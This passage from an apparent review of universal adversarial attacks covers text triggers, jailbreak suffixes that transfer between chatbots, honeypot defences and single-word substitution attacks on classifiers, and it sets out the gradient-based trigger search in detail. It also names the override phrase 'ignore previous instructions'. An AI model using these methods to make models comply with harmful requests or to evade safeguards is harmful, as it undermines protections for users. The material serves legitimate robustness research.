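Lu and colleagues found that matching small details of the target works poorly for a universal perturbation, because the perturbation cannot rely on details of any particular image. This agrees with the contrast that Park and colleagues found in classifiers. Lu and colleagues also trained a common starting perturbation on many different targets. From there, 50 steps of optimisation for a new target did at least as well as 300 steps from scratch, so perturbations for different targets seem to share some structure.

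Other studies extend the attacks to new settings. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once, and reports success rates of about 70% against each of two defences, compared with 56% for a rival method against one of them. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of universal attacks on cars guided by vision-language models. In that setting, the attack is a patch printed on a sign or wall, which has to work from any angle of approach and on whichever model the car uses.

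## Trigger phrases that can be added to any text

A universal trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when an attacker adds it to any text from a dataset. It is the text version of a universal perturbation. An attacker can put the same phrase in front of every review, article or question.

Researchers first wrote such phrases by hand. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested a model that answers questions by selecting operations such as "next", "last" and "min". Some irrelevant words also led the model to select these operations, so the researchers put them in short phrases that added nothing to the question. Four of these phrases combined reduced the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made of words with little influence on the model only reduced it to 27.1%, so the choice of words mattered much more than the presence of extra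 text.

### Searching for a trigger

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, replaced this handwork with an automatic search. Write $s$ for the trigger, $x$ for a text, and $f(s;x)$ for the model's output when the trigger stands in front of the text. The search looks for the trigger with the lowest expected loss:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(s;x))\right]$$

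Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of texts and $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. For a classifier, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $\tilde{y}$. Suppose one trigger raises that probability to 0.99 on one review but leaves it at 0.01 on another. Its average loss is about 2.3. A trigger that raises the probability to 0.6 on both reviews has a lower average loss, about 0.5, so the search would choose it over the first. Minimising the average loss therefore favours triggers that work on many texts, but the objective, unlike the definition for images, sets no minimum share of texts on which the trigger must succeed.

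The search starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and improves it over many batches of texts. For each position in the trigger, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of the current token and averages this gradient over the batch. If $e_i$ is the current embedding, $e'$ is that of a possible replacement and $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gradient, the replacement changes the average loss by approximately

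$$(e' - e_i)^\top \bar{g}_i$$

The search ranks every token in the vocabulary by this number, with the most negative first. Because the formula is only a linear estimate, the search then tests the top candidates on the batch and keeps those with the lowest actual loss.

The search makes the trigger universal by averaging each word's effect on the loss across inputs. Suppose one word would change the loss on three reviews by −3, +1 and +1, and another would change it by −1 on each. An attacker targeting only the first review would choose the first word. The universal search ranks the second word higher because its average change is −1, compared with −0.33 for the first.

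Wallace and colleagues also ran the search from several random starting points. The runs ended with similar losses, which they took as a sign that a model has several effective triggers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had similarly found that a single image network has many universal perturbations.

### Results on reviews, sentence pairs and questions

The first target was a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers banned words that express a sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review might change the correct answer. They searched for three words that would make the classifier label positive reviews as negative, and found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Similarly, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

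Longer triggers worked better. A single word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. The corresponding attack success rates are at least 47% for one word, 66% for three and 85% for ten, so the single word is a borderline case of a trigger that works on most inputs.

In the next experiment, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues added one word to the front of the hypothesis. They searched for trigger words on two models, ESIM and DA, and tested transfer on a third, DA with ELMo embeddings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

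| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | average of the five best words | 78.3 | 66.6 | 65.8 |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front of the hypothesis. The word is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. It may also change what the hypothesis means to a human reader, although the result is usually ungrammatical. "Championship" is less likely to change the meaning, and it reduced all three models' accuracy on entailment pairs to less than 1%.

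Accuracy on true contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 points on average, so the models were less vulnerable on this class than on others. This resistance held only for short triggers. A later study cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 80% to 23% with an eight-word trigger.

For entailment pairs, each of the five best words reduced every model's accuracy to below 2%. As with universal perturbations for images, an attacker could therefore vary the word from pair to pair with almost no loss of effectiveness.

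Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that find the answer to a question in a paragraph. They put the answer they wanted inside the trigger, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and optimised the tokens around it. The attack counted as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer. It succeeded on 46.7% of "where" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 48.3% of "who" questions, but only 31.6% of "why" questions. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other tokens, the success rate was 49.2%, so an attacker could reuse the surrounding tokens with a different answer.

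The last target was GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. A six-token trigger led its smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58% of samples from a larger version.

### Triggers that read naturally

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice. Its three words have an average frequency of 14 in the review dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, so a simple filter for rare words might catch it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for triggers that read more like English. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search adjusted those numbers to increase the classifier's loss, rather than replacing one token at a time, and kept them close to their starting values so that the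 generator would still produce fluent text.

They ran this search from 256 starting points and ranked the results by $m_1 + 0.05\,m_2$, where lower is better. Here $m_1$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack, and $m_2$ is GPT-2's average loss on the trigger's words, which is low for predictable text. A fluent trigger could therefore rank above a slightly more effective one. The next table compares accuracy, in percent, under eight-word triggers from their method and from Wallace and colleagues' method.

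| Texts attacked | No trigger | Natural trigger | Unrestricted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.00 | 26.95 | 15.51 |
| Negative reviews | 82.57 | 8.55 | 2.85 |
| Entailment pairs | 89.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Neutral pairs | 86.52 | 3.26 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83 | 26.78 | 23.02 |

On positive reviews, the natural triggers reduced accuracy by about 11 points less than the unrestricted triggers. On entailment pairs, both reduced it to zero. People judged 44% of the texts with natural triggers to be naturally written, compared with 23% for the unrestricted triggers and 83% for unaltered texts. The natural trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is close to grammatical but has no connection to the review that follows.

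A search restricted to natural-sounding triggers sometimes finds a more effective one than an unrestricted search does. This can happen only because no search tests every phrase, since the best trigger overall is at least as effective as the best natural-sounding one. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept only candidates that fit common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their best trigger reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, while the unrestricted method reduced it to 9%. On negative reviews the unrestricted method did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 9%, compared with 12% for the restricted one.

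These results look much stronger than those of Song and colleagues, but Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed words that express a sentiment. One of their triggers puts "wondrously radiant vitality" in front of a negative review. A person might reasonably call the combined text mixed, so the classifier's new answer isn't clearly an error. Writing "bad bad bad", a phrase chosen without any search, in front of positive reviews reduced accuracy to 38%. The 4% therefore partly measures how well the classifier responds to real expressions of opinion.

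Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to protect the classifier by generating new triggers after each round of training and adding them to the next round's data. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but the attack still worked on about half of the reviews.

### Honeypots for trigger searches

Defenders can also exploit the repetition of triggers. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) describes a defence that does this with a honeypot, a decoy that draws attackers into revealing themselves. The defence, DARCY, deliberately gives the classifier weaknesses that the defender already knows about.

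The defender chooses a few trapdoor words for each label. In the paper's example, "queen gambit" is a trapdoor for the positive label. The defender adds the phrase to copies of some negative reviews, labels these copies positive, and trains the classifier on them together with the ordinary data. The classifier learns to treat "queen gambit" as overwhelming evidence of a positive review. An attacker who searches for a trigger then tends to find the trapdoor or something close to it, since few other phrases reduce the loss as much. A second classifier examines the internal output of the first and flags texts that produce the trapdoor's characteristic response. This works better than looking for the exact words, because the attacker's search may end at a similar phrase.

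When attackers did not know about the trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of ordinary ones in most cases. The classifier's performance on ordinary texts stayed within about one point of its original level. In one case study, a three-token trigger cut a fake-news detector's accuracy from 75% overall to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. With three trapdoors, DARCY detected up to 99% of these attacks.

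Le and colleagues also tested DARCY against attackers with more knowledge. A cautious attacker can skip the 20 most promising tokens at each step of the search, assuming that some are traps. Against this attacker, DARCY caught only 1.6% of attacks on one BERT classifier of film reviews with a single trapdoor per label, but 89.4% with five. An attacker who knows that trapdoors exist can also build a copy of the detector and search for triggers that the copy misses. This defeated a single trapdoor almost completely, but ten or more trapdoors raised detection above 98%. Detection was much worse when the attacker had the real detector, whatever the number of trapdoors. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presented triggers designed so that DARCY could not distinguish them from ordinary text.

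DARCY's resistance to repeated searches depends on low diversity among the triggers they find. Le and colleagues started the search from random phrases and found that it usually ended at the same few triggers, so extra searches revealed little about the other trapdoors. They left open whether this holds for other models and datasets. A short list of discovered triggers may therefore partly reflect how the search works, and the model may have other weaknesses that the search rarely finds.

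### Transfer across models

The early triggers often worked on models the attacker had not used in the search, but less reliably. Wallace and colleagues' trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on its original model and 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% on three others. Searching on two copies of the original model raised those three rates to 28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3%, but lowered the rate on the original model to 34.4%. Song and colleagues moved natural triggers from an LSTM, an older kind of network, to BERT, whose accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

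Models built from the same base may share a weakness. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) searched for triggers on RoBERTa, a general language model, and tried them on classifiers the researchers had adapted from it for six tasks. With one version of the search, three-token triggers had average success rates of 27% to 46%, depending on the task. Three random words flipped 4% to 21% of texts, and five random words flipped 33% in one film-review dataset. Success rates for triggers therefore need a comparison with random words, just as fooling rates for images need one with random noise.

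Interest in transfer grew in 2023, when Zou and colleagues adapted the trigger search to chatbots. Their triggers made models comply with harmful requests, and triggers found on open models also worked on closed ones such as GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. They measured how many percentage points a trigger added to the share of requests that received a harmful response, so that a model's rate of harmful responses without the trigger didn't count toward the trigger's effect.

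Developers had trained six of the 13 models for safety with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses. Triggers that the researchers found on other models added close to zero points on all six. Triggers did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Some of the other models, such as Koala, were much easier targets. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier results with the original set-up, so they attribute their different conclusion mainly to their wider choice of models.

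Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) retitled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* for the final version, and changed "not universal" in the abstract to "not consistently transferable". The new wording fits the evidence better because they found strong transfer across inputs on some models.

That evidence comes from models that had learned to refuse harmful requests only by imitating examples. The researchers optimised triggers on 25 requests and tested them on 25 new requests from the same collection and on four other collections. On all four models in the main comparison, the triggers had a larger effect on the new requests than on the original 25. They also worked on subjects not covered during optimisation, though less well on one of the collections. The requests were similar in length and style, so the triggers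 might do worse on longer or more varied ones.

For models trained with preference optimisation, the search often produced triggers that failed on every request used in it, so they couldn't show whether working triggers would transfer to other inputs. This happened with two of the three triggers that the researchers optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 model. Meade and colleagues claim only that this kind of search rarely finds transferable triggers, not that such triggers are impossible.

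Image attacks on chatbots have a similar limit. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, an alternative version of the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, found partial transfer in only two settings. The models either started out identical and then trained on slightly different data, or were snapshots of a single model at different stages of training.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

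Triggers for reasoning models can be ordinary sentences, like the three that Rajeev and colleagues added to mathematics problems. The researchers report that DeepSeek R1's error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but a problem counts towards the higher figure if the model failed with any of the three sentences. If errors occurred at random on 1.5% of attempts, a model would make at least one error in three attempts about 4.4% of the time without any trigger. Real errors cluster on difficult problems, so the true figure for three unmodified attempts is probably lower, but the results for single sentences are still a better guide to reusability.

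Those results vary between models. The sentence that doubled R1's error rate hinted at a specific wrong number, so it was misleading as well as irrelevant. On a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the same sentence multiplied errors by only 1.24, while a piece of general financial advice multiplied them by 1.94. The fact about cats had no effect on R1 and multiplied the smaller model's errors by 1.24, although according to the paper's abstract, it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

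The sentences lengthened responses far more often than they caused wrong answers, so an attacker could more often succeed in wasting a company's computing budget. On R1, 28% of responses to the altered problems were more than one and a half times the original length, and 16% were more than twice the length. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26% and 10%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may respond differently.

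Irrelevant text written for a particular problem can do much more damage than text that fits any problem. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) cites a study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which an irrelevant clause reduced the accuracy of earlier models by up to 65%. A model can easily mistake those clauses for part of the calculation because they mention objects from the problem's story, which a sentence that fits every problem can't do.

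### One suffix for many documents

Researchers are still studying universal triggers in late 2026. *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) looks for triggers that make language models less useful, and a study from October measured reuse on a commercial system. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacks Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. A developer might use Jev to ask whether a news article is about sport or whether a patent concerns chemistry. The attacker can't change the question, but can add text to the end of the document.

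Common instructions to the model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, changed no correct answer in 10,240 tests on emails. The researchers then searched for one suffix per dataset on ten documents, excluding words that name the subject of the question so that the correct answer would stay the same. Across nine datasets, the suffixes flipped Jev's answer on 114 of 264 documents that the search had not used, or 43% (95% confidence interval 37% to 49%). Jev had originally been right and confident on all 264, and a neutral note flipped none of them.

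The rates behind this average vary widely. The table shows the percentage of documents flipped by the universal suffix and by separate searches for individual documents. Each rate for the universal suffix is based on 30 documents (24 for the newsgroup posts), and each rate for the separate searches is based on 20.

| Dataset | Universal suffix | Tailored suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 67 | 30 |
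| Encyclopedia entries | 63 | 5 |
| Short questions | 57 | 65 |
| Court decisions | 57 | 15 |
| Full scientific papers | 50 | 5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 42 | 55 |
| Online questions and answers | 33 | 45 |
| News texts | 10 | 30 |
| Scientific abstracts | 10 | 40 |

Only four of the nine suffixes worked on more than half of the documents. The other five are reusable but not universal, if a universal suffix must work on most inputs. Liu and colleagues call all nine universal, meaning that each is a single text applied to every document.

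On four datasets the universal suffix beat the tailored ones because its search was larger. The universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, while each tailored search had only 2,000 queries. The share of documents flipped by tailored searches was still rising when the queries ran out. Tailored suffixes could in principle do at least as well, because an attacker could always use the universal suffix as the tailored one.

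Liu and colleagues also applied each suffix to the other eight datasets, which had different documents and a different question. The average success rate over these 72 combinations was 18%, and 11 of them had a rate of at least 50%. The most effective suffix by far came from the full scientific papers. It flipped half of the held-out papers, but between 90% and 100% of the news texts, encyclopedia entries, abstracts, patents and newsgroup posts.

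The two lowest rates in the table come from the suffixes found on news texts and abstracts, which each flipped only 10% of their own held-out documents. But a suffix found elsewhere flipped at least 90% of the same kinds of document. The low rates therefore arose because the search failed to find a good suffix, not because Jev was resistant to universal suffixes on those datasets. A low success rate for one trigger doesn't rule out a much more reusable trigger for the same texts.

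## Replacement words that work in many texts

Unlike a trigger phrase, a replacement removes part of the original text. If an attacker changes "brilliant" to "brainy" in a film review and the classifier's label switches to negative, the cause may be the new word, the loss of the old one, or both. Triggers usually go at the start or end of every text, but a replacement goes wherever there is a suitable word, or wherever the change most affects the classifier. The new word must also suit the sentence, which limits where an attacker can reuse it.

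Because of these differences, different researchers have tried to reuse rules that swap one particular word for another, trained methods that choose new edits for each text, or single words that can replace almost anything.

### Rules that swap one word for another

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for rules of the form $a \to c$, which replace the first occurrence of $a$ in a text with $c$. For example, the rule movie → film turns "Great movie!" into "Great film!"

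They began with single sentences. Translation software turned each sentence into Portuguese and French and back again, which produced paraphrases, and the researchers kept those that changed the model's answer. To check that a paraphrase $x'$ meant the same as the original $x$, they computed

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the translation round trip turns $x$ into $x'$. Dividing by $P(x \mid x)$ makes the scores comparable between sentences, since a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them.

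They then generalised each successful paraphrase into several candidate rules. For example, changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" gives rules such as, from broadest to narrowest, What → Which, What NOUN → Which NOUN and What color → Which color. They discarded rules that kept the meaning less than 90% of the time. What → Which was discarded because it produces questions such as "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, they selected a set that changed the model's answers on as many different inputs as possible.

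Each rule worked on only a small share of inputs. On a classifier of film reviews, changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of the correct predictions, changing "movie" to "film" flipped 2%, and changing "film" to "movie" flipped 1%. On a model that answers questions about pictures, changing "What NOUN" to "Which NOUN" flipped 3.9%, and changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%. These percentages include inputs that the rule doesn't match. If "movie" appeared in a fifth of the reviews, an overall rate of 2% would mean 10% of the reviews that contain the word. A rule's reusability is therefore how often it applies multiplied by how often it succeeds where it applies.

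No single rule from Ribeiro and colleagues came close to working on most inputs, although they call their rules "universal". Several rules together flipped more predictions. The researchers asked 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules, and then to judge 20 automatic ones for each task. The automatic rules that each person accepted, up to ten, flipped 14.2% of predictions on the picture questions and 10.9% on the reviews. The rules people wrote themselves flipped 3.0% and 3.3%. On average, people accepted only 8.7 of the 20 automatic rules for picture questions, compared with 17.3 for reviews. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned "What is on?" into "What is in?"

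Developers could also use the rules to correct their models. Retraining on texts altered by the most widely accepted rules cut the error rate on altered inputs from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The test used the same rules as the retraining, so other rules might still have fooled the models.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, made the rules specific to a label. For example, brilliant → brainy applies only if the correct label is positive. They tried each allowed synonym in every training text that contained the original word and averaged the effect on the scores. If $\hat{x}$ is the text after the replacement and $g_z$ is the score for label $z$, the strength of a rule $w \to \hat{w}$ for texts with correct label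 $y$ is

$$h(y, w \to \hat{w}) = \text{mean}\left[\, g_y(x) - g_y(\hat{x}) + \sum_{z \neq y} \big(g_z(\hat{x}) - g_z(x)\big) \right]$$

With two labels, this is the average drop in the margin. The search for universal triggers also averages over texts, but it uses gradients to estimate the effect of most words, while this method runs the model on every altered text.

The scores came from six networks, which the researchers chose so that attacks on them would also work on a pool of 63 networks. To attack a new text, they applied the strongest matching rules first and stopped once they had changed 30% of the words. They sent no queries to the model under attack. Averaged over all 63 networks, the rules succeeded on 69.0% of news articles and 87.7% of film reviews. PWWS, an attack that searches for synonyms separately for each text, succeeded on 69.1% of the articles, with about 176 queries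 per text, and 92.0% of the reviews, with about 98. The rules worked less often against BERT than against most of the networks, succeeding on 33.0% of the articles and 58.3% of the reviews.

Those rates are for the whole list of rules. Each rule could be weak on its own, because the 30% limit allows about nine changes in a typical film review and twelve in a news article. Still, the list transfers well across both texts and models. The researchers repeated the procedure for pairs of sentences and tested the resulting rules on three models that were not used to find them. The success rates were between 68% and 74%, similar to those of an attack that made about 24 queries per text.

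### A shared method for choosing edits

An attacker can also reuse the method of choosing replacements without reusing the replacements. Maimon and Rokach (2022), in *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, object that adding the same phrase to every text makes the texts noticeably unnatural. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train a single policy that chooses which words to replace in each text and with which synonyms.

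After training on as few as 500 texts, the policy could efficiently find successful edits in new ones. The researchers applied it to film reviews, Wikipedia comments, medical abstracts and pairs of sentences. *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification* (2019) had earlier looked for rules that could make any text adversarial.

A policy gives the attacker much of the benefit of a universal perturbation because it reduces the searching needed for each new text. It isn't universal in the sense used for images, which requires a single fixed perturbation. It could use a different word every time, so high diversity among the words doesn't rule out a reusable method.

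### The success matrix

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, measured how reusable each word in a classifier's vocabulary was. They had noticed that attacks allowed to change several words often changed only one. CLARE, an attack that takes its candidates from a language model, needed only one change in 66.2% of its successful attacks on film reviews and 38.6% of those on news. The same words also kept recurring. For example, a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology news when "online" was inserted.

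The study starts from the set $D^+$ of training texts that the classifier labels correctly, and the vocabulary $V$. The success matrix $A$ has one row per text and one column per word:

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if replacing some word in text } i \text{ with word } j \text{ makes the label wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flip capability of a word, written $\kappa$ (kappa), is the average of its column:

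$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_i A_{i,j}$$

The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, written $\rho$ (rho), is the share of zeros in the whole matrix:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D^+|\,|V|}\sum_{i,j}(1 - A_{i,j})$$

Here is a made-up matrix with four texts and three words.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
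| Text 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Seven of the twelve entries are zeros, so $\rho$ is 7/12, or about 0.58. An attacker who may try all three words succeeds on three of the four texts, because three rows contain at least one 1. The attack success rate therefore depends on how many rows contain a 1, whereas reusability depends on the columns. A list of successful attacks usually records only one 1 per row.

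The two measures have a simple relationship. Summing the ones in the formula for $\rho$ gives $|D^+|\,|V|$, which cancels the denominator. The rest is the sum of all the entries $A_{i,j}$, which one can add up column by column:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \left(\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_i A_{i,j}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \kappa(w_j)$$

Robustness is thus one minus the average flip capability. In the example, the average is $(0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.42$, so robustness is again 0.58. Because $\rho$ depends only on an average, it doesn't show whether any word is universal. A $\rho$ of 0.9 could mean that every word flips 10% of texts, or that a tenth of the words flip every text and the others flip none.

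### Flip rates on news and film reviews

Xu and colleagues calculated the exact matrix for two BERT classifiers by trying every word in every position. One sorts news articles into four topics, and the other labels film reviews positive or negative. The calculations took 197 and 115 hours on a single graphics processor.

Nearly every word could flip some texts. 95% of words flipped at least 6.5% of the news articles and at least 12.4% of the film reviews. The values of $\rho$ were 90.9% and 83.8%, so the average word flipped 9.1% of news articles and 16.2% of reviews. The top 0.1% of words, some 20 or 30, flipped at least 38.7% of news articles and 49.4% of reviews. *Single Word Change is All You Need* describes these last two figures as maximums ("as much as"), but an appendix to its first version gives "Linux" a flip capability of 49% on news, so 38.7% must be the group's minimum.

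Even the best words for news therefore flip just under half of the articles. But a word with a flip capability below 50% can still be close to universal for one class, because a word usually pushes texts towards one label and can't do much to texts that already have that label. Seven of the ten strongest words for news are related to technology, one of the four topics. If the articles divide equally between the topics and "Linux" flips only articles on the other three, it succeeds on about 65% of those. On the film reviews, most of the top ten words are negative, such as "never". A word that flipped 49.4% of all reviews by affecting only the positive half would succeed on nearly every positive review.

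In the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) reports this result as showing that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all changed labels. This confuses how often a word succeeds with its share of all successes. On the film reviews, the average word flips 16.2% of texts, so the top 0.1% of words could supply at most 0.6% of the successes in the matrix, even if each of them flipped every review. A few words work in many texts, but the successes involve almost the entire vocabulary.

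### An attack with only fifty words

The exact calculation is too slow for most uses, so Xu and colleagues also devised an estimation procedure. It masks each word of a text in turn and, like the search for triggers, uses gradients to rank the possible replacements. It tests the most promising ones on the classifier, stopping after a fixed number of failures in a row, normally 512. It then tries the words that have already flipped the most other texts with the same label. The procedure misses some successes, so it underestimates $\kappa$ and overestimates $\rho$.

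SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability, tries them in different positions, and chooses the successful version that best combines fluency with similarity to the original. An attack counts as a success only if a sentence-comparison program rates the two versions at least moderately similar. Against BERT, SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of news articles and 93.5% of film reviews, compared with 84.4% and 90.0% for CLARE, which may change several words.

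These rates are much higher than those of any single word because the attacker has 50 words to choose from. The rate on news is lower than it would be if the 50 words succeeded independently, partly because of the similarity requirement and probably also because the words tend to work on the same articles. For example, a list of mostly technology words has little effect on articles that are already about technology.

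Preparing the attack's word list takes many more queries than running the attack. According to the first version of *Single Word Change is All You Need*, estimating flip capability takes 12,242 queries per film review. Each attack then needs about 470 queries, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. If the attacker prepares the list on 1,000 reviews, the total number of queries falls below CLARE's only after roughly 12,400 attacks. The preparation also needs gradients, so the attacker must have access to the classifier's parameters or get the word list from someone who does.

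As a defence, Xu and colleagues trained the classifiers further on altered texts. For half of each training batch, they used the gradient to choose single-word replacements predicted to be harmful. The rest was a mix of original texts, texts with a random replacement and texts containing words typical of another class. The table gives SP-Attack's success rate, in percent, before and after this training.

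| Texts | BERT | distilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 82.7 → 33.7 | 89.9 → 43.1 | 78.7 → 14.9 |
| Film reviews | 93.5 → 61.8 | 73.2 → 73.4 | 85.9 → 26.9 |
| Short sentiment sentences | 82.1 → 68.8 | 85.1 → 73.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 → 64.4 | 94.2 → 68.4 | 86.1 → 32.3 |

The rate fell by an average of about 30 percentage points for BERT, 21 for distilBERT and 43 for RoBERTa, but it didn't fall at all in two of the twelve cases. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than two points.

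An attack can succeed often even when the average $\rho$ is high, because the attacker needs only one word that works in one position. After the defence, BERT's $\rho$ on the film reviews used for training was 99.8%, meaning that the average word flipped only 0.2% of them. On new reviews $\rho$ was 83.1%, and the attack still succeeded on 61.8%. The classifier had mostly learned to resist changes to texts it had trained on.

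### Choice of position and loss of meaning

A word's flip capability overstates how well it would work if the attacker couldn't choose where to put it. The matrix contains a 1 if any position works, so a 43-word news article gives the attacker 43 attempts. If a word had a 2% chance of success in each position, independently of the others, it would flip 58% of 43-word articles but only 33% of 20-word sentences. Universal triggers are normally inserted at a fixed position, so a flip capability of 49% is weaker evidence of universality than a trigger's 49% success rate.

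Choosing the position also lets the attacker delete the most important word in the text. This may explain why almost every word in the vocabulary flips the classification of at least a few percent of texts. The rates for ordinary words can therefore serve as a baseline, as random noise does for images. "Linux" flips 49% of news articles, while the average word flips 9%, so most of the effect seems to come from "Linux" itself.

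Flip capability also doesn't measure meaning or fluency. The matrix counts every changed label as a success, even if the new sentence is nonsense or the new label is correct. For example, "never" can easily turn praise into criticism, which makes the new label correct, while "Linux" is unlikely to turn a football report into technology news.

SP-Attack filters for meaning and fluency. Human judges agreed that the original label still applied to 87% of its altered news articles and 93% of its altered reviews, compared with 82% and 83% for CLARE. If SP-Attack's percentages held for all its successes, counting only those that kept their label would lower its success rate from 82.7% to about 72% on news and from 93.5% to about 87% on reviews. However, the judges saw only texts on which all three compared attacks had succeeded, and these may not be typical.

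### Synonyms that aren't synonyms

Attacks that draw on lists of synonyms should avoid this problem, but the lists are often poor. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news articles. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several groups, and PWWS uses all of them. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could reasonably replace "recommend", but WordNet also offers "urge", which fits only another sense of the word.

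Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense. Software determined the sense of each word, so these figures are approximate, but occasional mistakes would not explain such a large gap.

Other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each word in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together. On average, these included 0.22 synonyms with the right sense and 1.01 with the wrong sense. Thirty candidates from BERT included even fewer. Most of the other words were unrelated to the original.

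The published examples have similar faults, with replacements that aren't synonyms in context. One of the altered articles that fooled all 63 of Yuan and colleagues' networks changes the company name "Nortel Networks" to "Nortel Web", and another changes "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush". A reader could still identify the topic of either article, so the classifiers did make errors.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if it keeps its correct label, and natural if it is clear and people can't easily detect the change. "Nortel Web" is valid but unnatural, while adding "never" to a positive review can read naturally but change the correct label.

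How people judge these attacks depends on the question they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask only how "similar" two texts are. It recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning and requiring an average of at least 4 on a five-point scale. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked crowdworkers a question of this kind, and they generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning. Replacements from PWWS scored lower when people saw them in context than when people saw only the two words.

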